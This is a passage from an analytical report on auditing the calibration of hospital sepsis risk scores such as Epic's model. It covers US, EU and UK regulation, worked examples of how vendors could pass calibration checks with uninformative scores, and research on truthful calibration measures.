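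Likelihood ratios are more useful to a hospital than an AUROC because they can be converted into risks. If 20% of the tested patients have sepsis, a patient in the highest band has a risk of about 67%. If only 4% have it, the risk is about 26%. The hospital has to supply its own sepsis rate, and the calculated risks are right only if the ratios hold for its patients. So this evidence shows how well the bands separate patients, but the hospital still has to check the calibration.

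The FDA has not published a minimum AUROC or calibration slope for sepsis scores. Its reviewers judge whether the submitted studies support the use the company describes. A company whose software displays risk bands has less reason to submit calibration results than one whose software displays a percentage.

After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that involve their devices. Calibration drift would rarely trigger such a report. If a score gradually came to predict twice the true risk, people would notice only by comparing many predictions with outcomes.

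Local training also complicates clearance, because the FDA normally clears a particular product and each hospital's copy of version 2 is a different model. The agency lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A vendor could write retraining or recalibration at each site into such a plan, along with its own proposed calibration standard that each new copy would have to meet.

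### Duties on American hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. In 2024, HHS issued a rule that explicitly applied the ban to decision tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in 2025, but HHS appears to regard the requirements for decision tools as still in force, because ONC relied on them in October 2026.

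Epic's sepsis model uses age, so the duty applies to it. The rule doesn't name calibration or any other measure, but checking calibration by group is an obvious way to meet it. A hospital would need to look into a result like the difference Byrd and colleagues found between younger and older patients in the Deterioration Index's alerts.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss tools that disadvantage some groups. For example, the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but the hospital would have to suspect a problem before looking for one.

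ONC has pointed to Section 1557 as a safeguard, but HTI-5 removes a main source of the information that hospitals need to comply with it. The 31 attributes included what a tool predicted and whether it used characteristics such as race or age as inputs. In the notes to the 2024 rule, HHS said it might consider what information the developer had provided when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable.

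HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, largely by investigating complaints. Patients are unlikely to complain about a miscalibrated sepsis score, because they never see it.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI. Its seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring, an assessment of risk and bias, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is closer to what a calibration audit needs than anything in federal law, because it makes hospitals, which have the outcome data, responsible for the work, including after launch. But it sets no numerical standard, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. If the Joint Commission made monitoring an accreditation requirement, most hospitals would have to build a process for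 it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates risk scores through its device law and will soon also do so through its AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence and keep collecting data on the device once it is on the market. The regulation doesn't mention calibration or set a minimum for any performance measure.

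The AI Act adds more specific duties for AI in such devices, which it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy metrics and their values in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor performance throughout the system's life. Hospitals must also monitor how the system operates and inform the provider of risks.

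Article 9 comes closer to requiring a pass mark than any of the American rules, although each provider sets its own. A vendor could choose a minimum AUROC, meet it and declare it. Notified bodies could object if a product displayed percentage risks without any evidence of calibration, since an AUROC doesn't show whether those percentages are accurate. Much will depend on how notified bodies interpret "appropriate" and how the technical standards define it.

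These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that are already regulated, such as medical devices. The earlier one applies to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, so it may be unclear which date applies to a sepsis score that sorts patients in an emergency department.

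In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates risk scores as medical devices under regulations from 2002, long before hospitals ran continuous sepsis models. Much standalone software falls into the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance without outside review. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

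Newer rules cover devices after launch. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow a plan for collecting data on how their devices perform in use, and they must report serious incidents faster than before. These regulations do not single out calibration either.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, helped write TRIPOD+AI alongside researchers who have long argued for reporting calibration. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist, but it is not legally required.

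### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Names calibration? | Pass mark? | Check after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers, if a journal insists | Yes, as an example | No | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Nobody; reviewers choose to use it | Through its analysis questions | For the study, not the score | No |
| HTI-1 label (ends 28 December 2026) | Developers of certified records | No, only "validity" | No | Risk management by the developer |
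| HTI-5 | Developers of certified records | No | No | No |
| FDA device rules | Device makers, unevenly enforced | No fixed requirement | No | Incident reports |
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals with federal funding | No | No | Continuing duty, enforced mainly through complaints |
| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody; voluntary | No fixed requirement | No | Recommended to hospitals |
| EU device law | Device makers | No | No | By the maker |
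| EU AI Act (from 2027 or 2028) | Providers and hospitals | No, only "accuracy" | Set by the provider | By the provider, with hospitals' help |
| British device rules | Device makers | No | No | By the maker |

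## Passing an audit by matching the average event rate

The worry about calibration audits comes down to a short argument:

1. Auditors judge a risk score by its calibration.
2. A score that gives every patient the average event rate is calibrated.
3. So a vendor can pass an audit with a score that contains no information about individual patients.

A constant score can be calibrated. Score B gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 4%, and it had an O:E of 1 and an ECE of 0. A vendor can get a low ECE without knowing each hospital's rate precisely. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the sepsis rate after exclusions ran from 1.8% to 6.4%. A vendor that gave every patient at all four a risk of 4% would have had an ECE of 0.024 at Oregon, 0.022 at MetroHealth and 0.005 or less at the other two. The O:E ratio would have revealed the mismatch, at 1.6 in Oregon and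 0.45 at MetroHealth. But a vendor that trains its model on each hospital's own records, as Epic does with version 2, learns the local rate during training.

The claim that auditors judge scores by calibration is weak. No regulator sets a minimum for calibration, and Patel and colleagues compared Epic's tools on AUROC alone. A score that gives every patient the same risk has an AUROC of only 0.50.

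The conclusion therefore holds only for audits that check calibration alone. But a vendor that discards only part of a score's information could still pass an audit that checks both calibration and AUROC.

### Correcting the average keeps the information

Adjusting a score's predictions to match the event rate can be legitimate. Score C predicted 95 cases when 40 occurred. Multiplying each prediction by 40/95, or 0.42, turns 50% into 21% and 5% into 2.1%, which brings the predicted total to 40 and O:E to 1. ECE falls from 0.055 to 0.008, and the Brier score falls from 0.0408 to 0.0337, almost as good as Score A's 0.0335. The same 100 patients still have the highest predictions, so the AUROC is still 0.77.

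A small error remains because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the ratio between the groups' predicted risks. C gave its high-risk group ten times the risk of the others, when the real ratio was 15 to 1. Adjusting the odds instead, as an intercept update does, works better here. It also keeps predictions below 100%, whereas multiplying scores that are too low by 1.5 would turn a prediction of 80% into 120%.

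Either correction needs only one number per hospital and can change what doctors do. Suppose a doctor starts antibiotics when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 30% and orders more tests below that. With the original Score C, the doctor would give antibiotics to all 100 high-risk patients, 75 of whom do not have sepsis. With the corrected score, the doctor would test them first.

Some scores are unusable without such a correction. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a model based on blood measurements from 157 people, 53 of whom had sepsis. The researchers estimate that 5% to 15% of emergency patients with a suspected infection have sepsis, so the model's predictions would be far too high for this group. They say the model must be recalibrated before any clinical use. If the true rate were 10%, an intercept update would turn a prediction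 of 50% into about 18%.

Giving all 1,000 patients the average risk of 4% also brings Score C's O:E to 1. This collapsed score has an ECE of 0, compared with 0.008 for the corrected score. An auditor who ranked the two by ECE would therefore choose the collapsed score, although it can no longer identify the 100 patients who account for 25 of the 40 cases. An auditor who ranked them by Brier score would correctly choose the corrected score, which has the lower value (0.0337 against 0.0384).

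A vendor could also squeeze predictions towards the average without merging any patients, as in the flattened version of Score A. This would be a poor way to cheat, because the calibration slope would reveal it and the hospital could stretch the predictions back out. A vendor can only discard information and stay calibrated by giving the same prediction to patients whose risks differ.

### A minimum AUROC stops the constant but not a blunter score

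An auditor who requires an AUROC of at least 0.70 will reject Score B, but Score D meets that requirement. Score D starts from Score A and moves 100 of the low-risk patients, one of whom develops sepsis, into the high-risk group. It then assigns a risk of 13% to 200 patients, of whom 26 develop sepsis, and a risk of 1.75% to the other 800, of whom 14 do.

| | Score A | Score C, corrected | Score D | Score B |
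|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prediction | 25% for 100 patients | 21% for 100 patients | 13% for 200 patients | 4% for everyone |
| Lower prediction | 1.67% for 900 | 2.1% for 900 | 1.75% for 800 | None |
| O:E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 | Cannot be estimated |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Resolution | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0020 | 0 |
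| Brier score | 0.0335 | 0.0337 | 0.0364 | 0.0384 |
| Patients flagged at a 10% risk | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 25 | 25 | 26 | 0 |

Score D is perfect on every calibration measure in the table and beats the corrected Score C on ECE and slope, although Score C is far more useful. Score D's AUROC is only 0.04 below Score A's, but its resolution is less than half of Score A's. If the hospital sends an alert at a risk of 10%, nurses using Score D have to check twice as many patients to find one more case.

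Audits of this size could easily miss the difference in AUROC. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval around Score A's AUROC runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, which includes 0.73. An auditor who had only Score D would have no reason to think a better score was possible.

The vendor could go further and move 200 low-risk patients, three of them with sepsis, into the high-risk group. The score would then flag 300 patients to find 28 cases. Its AUROC would be 0.71, still above the minimum, but its resolution would be a quarter of Score A's.

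Raising the minimum AUROC to 0.75 would reject Score D, but where sepsis is hard to predict, it would also reject scores that vendors hadn't blunted. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.74 among patients triaged as most urgent, 18.2% of whom had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues attribute the model's lower AUROCs on wards and in intensive care to patients there being more alike, which narrows the range of predicted risk. A minimum strict enough to stop a vendor from blunting its score in an emergency department could therefore be impossible to meet in intensive care.

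### Ignoring information while staying calibrated

Researchers studying fairness in lending and criminal justice have described this problem in general terms. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that calibration is desirable but guarantees little, because a score can ignore relevant information and still be calibrated.

One example is a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same postal district default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with higher default rates. The bank bases its score only on the district and ignores each applicant's income and credit history. The score is calibrated, since applicants with the same score default at the same rate whatever their race. Yet the bank can use it to turn down nearly all Black applicants, including many who would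 have repaid. American lenders once did something very similar, known as redlining, which is now illegal.

Corbett-Davies and Goel then generalise the example. Anyone who has good risk estimates can pool some low-risk and high-risk people and give each of them the pool's average risk. The new scores are calibrated and closer to the average, so the number of people above a decision threshold may fall or rise, depending on whether the average is below or above the threshold. Score D is a mild version of this procedure, and Score B applies it to everyone.

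*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows how someone could use the procedure in a court. Suppose that 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and the court releases anyone with a risk below 30%. For Black defendants, the score uses prior arrests and other details to sort people into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, it ignores those details and assigns everyone 20%. Both sets of predictions match the actual reoffending rates, but the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

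The same paper describes a method that would work for almost any risk score. It adds random noise to accurate risk estimates, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the noisy estimates. The resulting predictions are calibrated but cluster around the average event rate, because the noise has destroyed some of the information. Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether the input data were already poor or somebody degraded them on purpose.

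Counting false alarms doesn't solve the problem either, and can make it worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to exceed a 25% risk threshold. They gradually made the predictions for Black defendants less precise by merging low-risk and high-risk people. By the time the two groups' false positive rates were equal, the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. A hospital that judged a sepsis score only by its false alarms would reward the same kind of damage, since a score that gives everyone 4% never triggers an alert set at 10%.

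A medical counterpart to the bank's score is easy to build from the Boston data. Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34, 2.7% of those by patients aged 34 to 69, and 7.0% of those by older patients. A score that simply gave each patient the rate for their age band would be perfectly calibrated in those data, overall and within each band. Its AUROC would be 0.68, higher than the 0.65 that Patel and colleagues got for version 1 of Epic's model by pooling other hospitals' results.

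An age score would be useless as an alarm because it would give a patient the same risk from arrival to discharge, however ill the patient became, and nobody's risk would exceed 7%. Splitting the Boston stays into those above and below version 2's threshold of 25 gives about four times the resolution of the age score. An audit that required only calibration and a modest AUROC would not reveal these weaknesses. Even checking calibration separately for men and women would probably find errors of only about half a percentage point, because sepsis occurred in 3.8% of men's stays and 2.9% of women's.

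### What a real score's calibration error measured

Version 2's results at Mass General Brigham show how ECE behaves for a score in use. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0–100 to 0–1, treated them as risks and compared them with outcomes under the three definitions of sepsis. The table compares the resulting ECEs with those of two constant scores.

| | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1 |
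|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| ECE of version 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| ECE plus the sepsis rate | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| ECE if everyone got 0% | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| ECE if everyone got 2% | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

A score that gave every patient the same risk, either 0% or 2%, would have beaten version 2 on all three definitions. Such a score could not have helped a nurse distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, whereas version 2 had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94.

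The sums in the third row, all close to 0.08, suggest why. A score's ECE can't be smaller than the gap between its average prediction and the overall event rate. If the score is too high in every group of patients, the ECE equals that gap, so adding the event rate to the ECE gives the average prediction. The three results therefore fit a score that averages about 8% and is too high throughout. Allowing for rounding, any average between 7.7% and 8.4% would fit all three.

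Dutta and colleagues did not draw this inference, which rests on rounded figures, but other results support it. No threshold in their study gave a PPV above 50%, so scores above 50 were too high when read as percentages. In the Boston data, the highest score per stay had a median of 3, a quarter of stays reached 13 or more, and 14% reached the threshold of 25. The average highest score was therefore nearly 6 or more, although only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Tuttle's team tested a copy of the model without local training, so its average may differ from the one at Mass General Brigham.

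If the inference is right, we can learn very little about the model from the differences between the three ECEs. For a score that averages 8%, the ECE must rise by one percentage point each time the event rate falls by one point. Dutta and colleagues instead take the lowest ECE, for Sepsis-3, as a sign of better agreement between predicted and observed risk. The model looked worst calibrated under SEP-1, where it ranked patients best, because SEP-1 counts the fewest patients as having sepsis.

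Dividing the scores by about 275 instead of 100 would then remove much of the error. It would bring the average down to the Sepsis-3 rate of 2.9% without changing the patients' ranking. Some error would probably remain at particular levels of risk, and a calibration plot of the corrected scores would show where.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Epic could object that this test is unfair because version 2's output is not a probability, so dividing it by 100 was arbitrary. The objection has some merit. NEWS, the early warning score that British hospitals use, adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A total of 7 doesn't mean a 7% risk, and nobody calls the score miscalibrated for that. If version 2's score is also just a scale, its ECE depends mostly on the number the auditor divides it by.

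The objection would be stronger if people had always described Epic's scores that way. Responding to the University of Michigan's audit of version 1, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model worked by "indicating the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) gives version 1's thresholds as percentages, citing an Epic report in which the positive predictive value was 16% at a 4% threshold and 50% at a 40% threshold. Both values are above their thresholds, as they should be if the scores are true risks. The article also reports that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have sepsis, rises from 93% to 97% as the threshold goes up. It should fall, since a higher threshold leaves more sepsis cases unflagged, so the figures may contain an error.

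The Deterioration Index has the same ambiguity. Byrd and colleagues describe it as a "probabilistic score between 0 and 100", but the risks they observed were far lower than its scores.

If a vendor says its score isn't a probability, an auditor can't test the score's calibration, so the vendor has no reason to match the average event rate. The hospital then has to work out what each score means, and until it does, clinicians will tend to read a number from 0 to 100 as a percentage.

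A score that is too high may also count against the vendor in other parts of an audit. Dutta and colleagues plotted decision curves, which show the net benefit of acting on a score at each level of risk a hospital might choose as its threshold. The net benefit is positive only if the PPV is higher than the chosen risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, a threshold of 18 gave a PPV of 19.5%, only slightly above the 18% required. The researchers concluded that the model gave a net benefit only at low thresholds. When a score is too high, part of the lack of benefit at higher thresholds comes from its scale. If each score were converted to its observed risk, the patients above any threshold would have at least that much risk on average, and the net benefit would never be negative.

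### Whether any vendor has done it

A brief search found no documented case of a vendor making a clinical score less informative in order to look better calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* likewise reports "no evidence" that organisations had deliberately ignored relevant information when building risk scores. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the same paper shows that outsiders can't detect the practice from scores and outcomes alone.

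The paper adds that carelessness can have the same effect. A standard model trained on the Broward County data had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS, the commercial score the paper examined. A vendor that never looked for useful inputs could unintentionally produce a calibrated score that does a poor job of separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and patients would be no better off than if the vendor had done so deliberately.

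The errors in Epic's scores are better evidence against gaming than the lack of a known case. A vendor gaming calibration by matching the average event rate would at least get the average right. Version 2 and the Deterioration Index both gave scores that were too high when read as risks, and the Deterioration Index's were far too high. It looks as if Epic paid little attention to calibration or never meant its scores to be read as percentages.

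The closest example of a vendor cutting back on information is Epic's revision of its sepsis model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. This discards some statistical information, because patients who get antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. But the stated aim was to improve accuracy and make the alerts more meaningful, with no mention of calibration. Antibiotic orders mostly showed that a doctor already suspected an infection, and Wong and colleagues list their use as a predictor among the likely reasons for version 1's poor performance. An auditor who penalised vendors simply for dropping a predictive input would have objected to a change that made the alerts more useful.

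## Whether calibration measures reward honest forecasts

A vendor can look better calibrated without discarding any information. Even if it knew every patient's true risk, it could often lower its measured calibration error by reporting different risks. Because of chance, outcomes rarely match even perfect predictions exactly, and a vendor can choose its predictions so that less of the mismatch counts as error.

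Researchers call a measure truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose T patients have true risks p = (p₁, …, p_T), the vendor reports r = (r₁, …, r_T), and y = (y₁, …, y_T) records who had the event. A measure M is truthful if, for every p and every r,

E[M(p, y)] ≤ E[M(r, y)]

where E is the average over all the outcomes that the true risks could produce. It is strictly truthful if only the true risks reach the minimum. Van Calster and colleagues use the word "proper" for this property. AUROC is truthful but not strictly, because it depends only on ranking.

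### Why honest predictions can have a higher ECE

Scores A and B both had an ECE of 0 in the example because exactly 25 of the 100 high-risk patients and 15 of the other 900 developed sepsis. In a real audit, the counts would vary. If A's predictions are the true risks, the count among the 100 patients will differ from 25 by about 3.5 on average, and the count among the 900 will differ from 15 by about 3.1. ECE adds the absolute differences and divides by the 1,000 patients, so A's expected ECE is about 6.5 / 1,000, or 0.0065.

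Score B puts everyone in one group, where an excess of cases among the high-risk patients can offset a shortfall among the rest. The total number of cases differs from the predicted 40 by only about 4.6 on average, so B's expected ECE is 0.0046.

B also cannot do worse than A in any single audit. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes, and that the same holds for the other calibration measures known at the time. For ECE, this is because the error of a constant prediction is the gap between total predicted and total observed cases, and the gaps in separate groups always add up to at least that much.

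A constant forecast's advantage over an honest one grows as an auditor uses more bins. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider n events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With m bins, the honest forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is of order √(m/n), while forecasting 50% for every event gives an ECE of order 1/√n. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's error is about three times as large.

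### Making up for last quarter's luck

A forecaster who sees outcomes as they come in can do even better. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equal blocks of events: fair coin flips, then events that never happen, then events that always happen.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a vendor scores 100 patients a quarter for sepsis risk, the hospital sends the vendor the outcomes after each quarterly audit, and the auditor keeps a running ECE over all the patients so far. In the first quarter, every patient has a true risk of 50%. In the second, the vendor knows that nobody will develop sepsis, and in the third it knows that everybody will.

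An honest vendor predicts a 50% risk of sepsis in the first quarter, 0% in the second, and 100% in the third. The last two predictions are exactly right, so all of its error comes from the first quarter. If 56 of the first 100 patients develop sepsis, its expected calibration error (ECE) over the 300 patients is 6/300, or 0.02.

A strategic vendor also predicts a 50% risk for the 100 patients in the first quarter. When it learns that 56 of them had sepsis, it predicts 50% for 12 second-quarter patients it knows will not develop sepsis. The auditor then finds that 56 of the 112 patients with a predicted risk of 50% had sepsis, so the ECE is 0. If only 44 of the first-quarter patients had had sepsis, the vendor would have waited for the third quarter and predicted 50% for 12 patients it knew would develop sepsis, which again makes 56 cases among 112 patients.

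The honest vendor's expected ECE is about 0.23/√T for T patients, which is 0.013 for 300 patients and 0.0013 for 30,000. The strategic vendor can always reach 0, but this harms patients, because either 12 safe patients get a score that would probably trigger an alert or 12 patients with sepsis get a lower score than they should.

### Scoring one patient at a time

The Brier score exposes this vendor. With 56 cases in the first quarter, it rises from 0.083 for the honest predictions to 0.093 for the strategic ones. Each patient's contribution depends only on that patient's prediction and outcome, so nothing the vendor reports later can repair an earlier miss. For a patient with true risk p and reported risk r, the expected contribution is

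p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The vendor can't change p(1 − p), so it does best by setting the reported risk r equal to the true risk p. If the true risk is 25%, the expected contribution is 0.188 for an honest report and 0.232 for a report of 4%.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and reports r, the expected score is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, where the expected score is lowest. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules.

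Some reasonable-looking scores are improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a risk other than the one they believe. For a patient with true risk p and reported risk r, the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome has an expected value of p + (1 − 2p)r, which is lowest at r = 0 whenever p is below 50%. A vendor judged on it would do best by giving nearly every hospital patient a sepsis risk of 0%. F1, which combines PPV with the share of cases caught, is also improper. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved, while F1 and most other summaries of how well a threshold classifies patients got worse.

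The Brier score is not a calibration measure, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips gets 0.25 however many flips there are. Researchers want a calibration measure to be complete, meaning that the measured error of a calibrated score shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that the measured error of a miscalibrated score does not. Since 2024, theorists have published a series of papers on whether a measure can be complete, sound and truthful at once.

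### Building a truthful calibration measure

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) defined what it means for a calibration measure to reward honest forecasts in sequential prediction. They found large gaps between the scores of honest and strategic forecasters under every established measure that was both complete and sound.

One of those measures was smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the predicted risk. A strategic forecaster can score better than an honest one on this measure even when no patient's outcome is certain. For any series of T independent events whose probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while a strategic forecaster's can shrink almost as fast as 1/T.

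Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to toss a coin for each prediction, calculate the smooth calibration error on the predictions the coins select, and average over all possible selections. The strategic vendor cannot cancel its first-quarter error exactly if it doesn't know which patients will count. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error under this measure is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest anyone could achieve. The measure is therefore approximately truthful, and it is also complete and sound.

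Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, wanted a measure that also protects people who act on the forecasts. They require the error to be at least a fixed fraction of the most any decision-maker could lose by trusting the predictions instead of the best single constant forecast. They prove that such a measure, if complete, cannot be truthful in general. Decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can greatly change the measured error. U-Calibration, an existing measure of this loss, also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

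The conflict mostly disappears under milder conditions. Qiao and Zhao's own measure finds the risk level at or below which predicted and observed cases differ most, then applies the coin-toss method. It is truthful to within a constant factor when the outcomes are independent. If the true risks include random noise, it is truthful to within a factor that grows very slowly as the noise shrinks, plus a small extra error. Independence is a fair assumption for most sepsis patients, though less so during an outbreak.

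Hartline and colleagues (2025) achieved exact truthfulness in a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits a whole batch of predictions before seeing any outcomes. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, splits the patients at a random risk level q between 0 and 1. It takes the gap between predicted and observed cases on each side, squares both gaps, adds them and divides by T². The final value is the average over all possible q. Its expected value is

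E[ATB(r, y)] = ATB(r, p) + (1/T²) × Σpₜ(1 − pₜ)

Honest reporting makes the first term zero, and the vendor cannot affect the second.

Squaring the gaps works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. For Score A, the expected squared miss is 18.75 among the 100 high-risk patients, 14.75 among the other 900, and 33.5 for all 1,000 together. Merging the groups therefore gains the vendor nothing, whereas it reduced the expected ECE from 0.0065 to 0.0046. ECE can be made truthful in a similar way, by using bins with equal numbers of patients and squaring the gaps.

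Lu and colleagues extended the method to scores that choose among several outcomes, such as sepsis, another infection or neither. Auditors of such scores often check only the probability of the most likely outcome, so a vendor can change what the auditor checks by changing which outcome the score ranks as most likely. Lu and colleagues close this loophole by adding a small penalty for wrong classifications.

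They tested their truthful measures on nine image classifiers, using 5,000 test images. With the usual measure, changing the number of bins could make the more accurate versions of a classifier look worse calibrated. With the truthful measures, the more accurate versions generally had lower calibration error whatever the number of bins. The guarantee behind this result covers only predictors that are already close to calibrated, and Epic's scores were not close to calibrated when read as percentages.

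Whether a measure could be exactly truthful for sequential prediction was an open question until Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure, meaning one that can tell good calibration from bad, can be, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the first half of the patients have a true risk of 50% and the second half are certain to develop sepsis. Very rarely, nobody in the first half will develop it. An honest vendor then has a terrible record, with no cases among its 50% predictions. If it goes on predicting 50% for the second half, exactly half of all its patients will have sepsis and its record will look perfect. A complete and sound measure must score the second record better, so a vendor that is honest except in this rare situation does better on average than one that is always honest.

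That version assumes that the order of the patients doesn't matter. The full proof drops this assumption by changing a calibrated record, patient by patient, into a miscalibrated one. The expected error must rise at some step, and at that step a vendor can gain by misreporting.

The proof guarantees only a minute gain. For 100 patients and a 50% risk, it is about 3 × 10⁻³² of the difference in error between the calibrated and miscalibrated records. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures that are extremely close to truthful. They subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

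The allowance is a problem at hospital scale because it can exceed a score's calibration error. It equals T^(−α), where T is the number of stays and the auditor chooses α between 0 and ½. With α = ¼ and 10,000 stays, the allowance is 0.1, well above Score C's smooth calibration error of 0.055, so the auditor would penalize C's inflated predictions only through their effect on the small Brier term. A larger α shrinks the allowance but weakens the guarantee.

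### Full marks for an uninformative score

A truthful measure gives forecasters no incentive to misreport, but it need not reward informative forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a measure that gave every score an error of 0 would be perfectly truthful. Completeness adds to the problem because it requires the error of every calibrated score to approach zero, even if the score gives all patients the average risk.

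With the case counts from the original example, Scores A, B and D all have an ATB of 0. Score C, which sorts patients exactly as well as A, has an ATB of 0.0024. ATB is perfectly truthful, but an auditor who used it to rank the four scores would put C last and could not tell the other three apart.

A more informative score does get a small reward when the audited patients are a random sample from a larger population. Lu and colleagues prove that no truthful measure gives a more informative calibrated score a higher expected error than a less informative one. For ATB, Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated score's expected error is its expected Brier score divided by T. In an audit of 1,000 stays, the expected error is 0.0000335 for Score A and 0.0000384 for Score B.

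The difference between A's and B's ATB is too small to use. Chance alone would move B's ATB by about 0.000054 from one audit to the next, roughly 11 times that difference. More patients would not help, because the difference and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/T. With the Brier score, the gap between A and B stays at about 0.005 while the noise shrinks, so a large enough audit will separate them.

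### What a vendor could gain in practice

A vendor can use later predictions to cancel earlier calibration errors only if it sees outcomes for individual patients between reports. The hospital holds those outcomes, and the vendor sees none of them in a one-off silent-mode audit of a fixed model. The vendor also gains nothing from this tactic if the auditor calculates a separate ECE for each quarter instead of pooling the quarters, because predictions in a later quarter cannot cancel errors from an earlier one.

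A vendor would also need to know each patient's true risk much better than it does. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients well, but that takes far less knowledge. Hospitals have plenty of patients who are almost certain not to develop sepsis, so a vendor could add some of them to a group that had too many cases. Making up for too few cases is harder, because the vendor needs patients with a higher risk than the group's. Score A has nobody above 25%, so its vendor could not make up for a shortfall in the high-risk group.

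A hospital that retrains or recalibrates a score every quarter is better placed to game a calibration measure, since it sees the outcomes and has some control over the predictions. But ordinary recalibration doesn't do this. If 56 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 50% developed sepsis, the hospital would predict about 56% for similar patients in the next quarter, rather than offset the error by giving 50% to patients it believed were safe.

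A vendor also has little to gain from dishonest forecasts in a large audit, because they can cancel only the error that chance produces. With ten bins, the expected ECE of an honest score is at most √(10 × ȳ(1 − ȳ)/N), where ȳ is the event rate and N the number of patients. For the 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of which involved sepsis, this bound is 0.0012. Version 2's ECE there was 0.05, about 40 times as large. Epic could have reduced the ECE far more by correcting the score's average than by cancelling chance error.

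Chance matters more at a small hospital. With 2,000 stays and a sepsis rate of 4%, the same formula gives 0.014, which is more than the 0.008 error left in Score C after its average is corrected. An auditor who chose between vendors by ECE at that hospital could easily pick the less informative score, even if every vendor had reported its risks honestly.

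## Why calibration changes once clinicians act on a score

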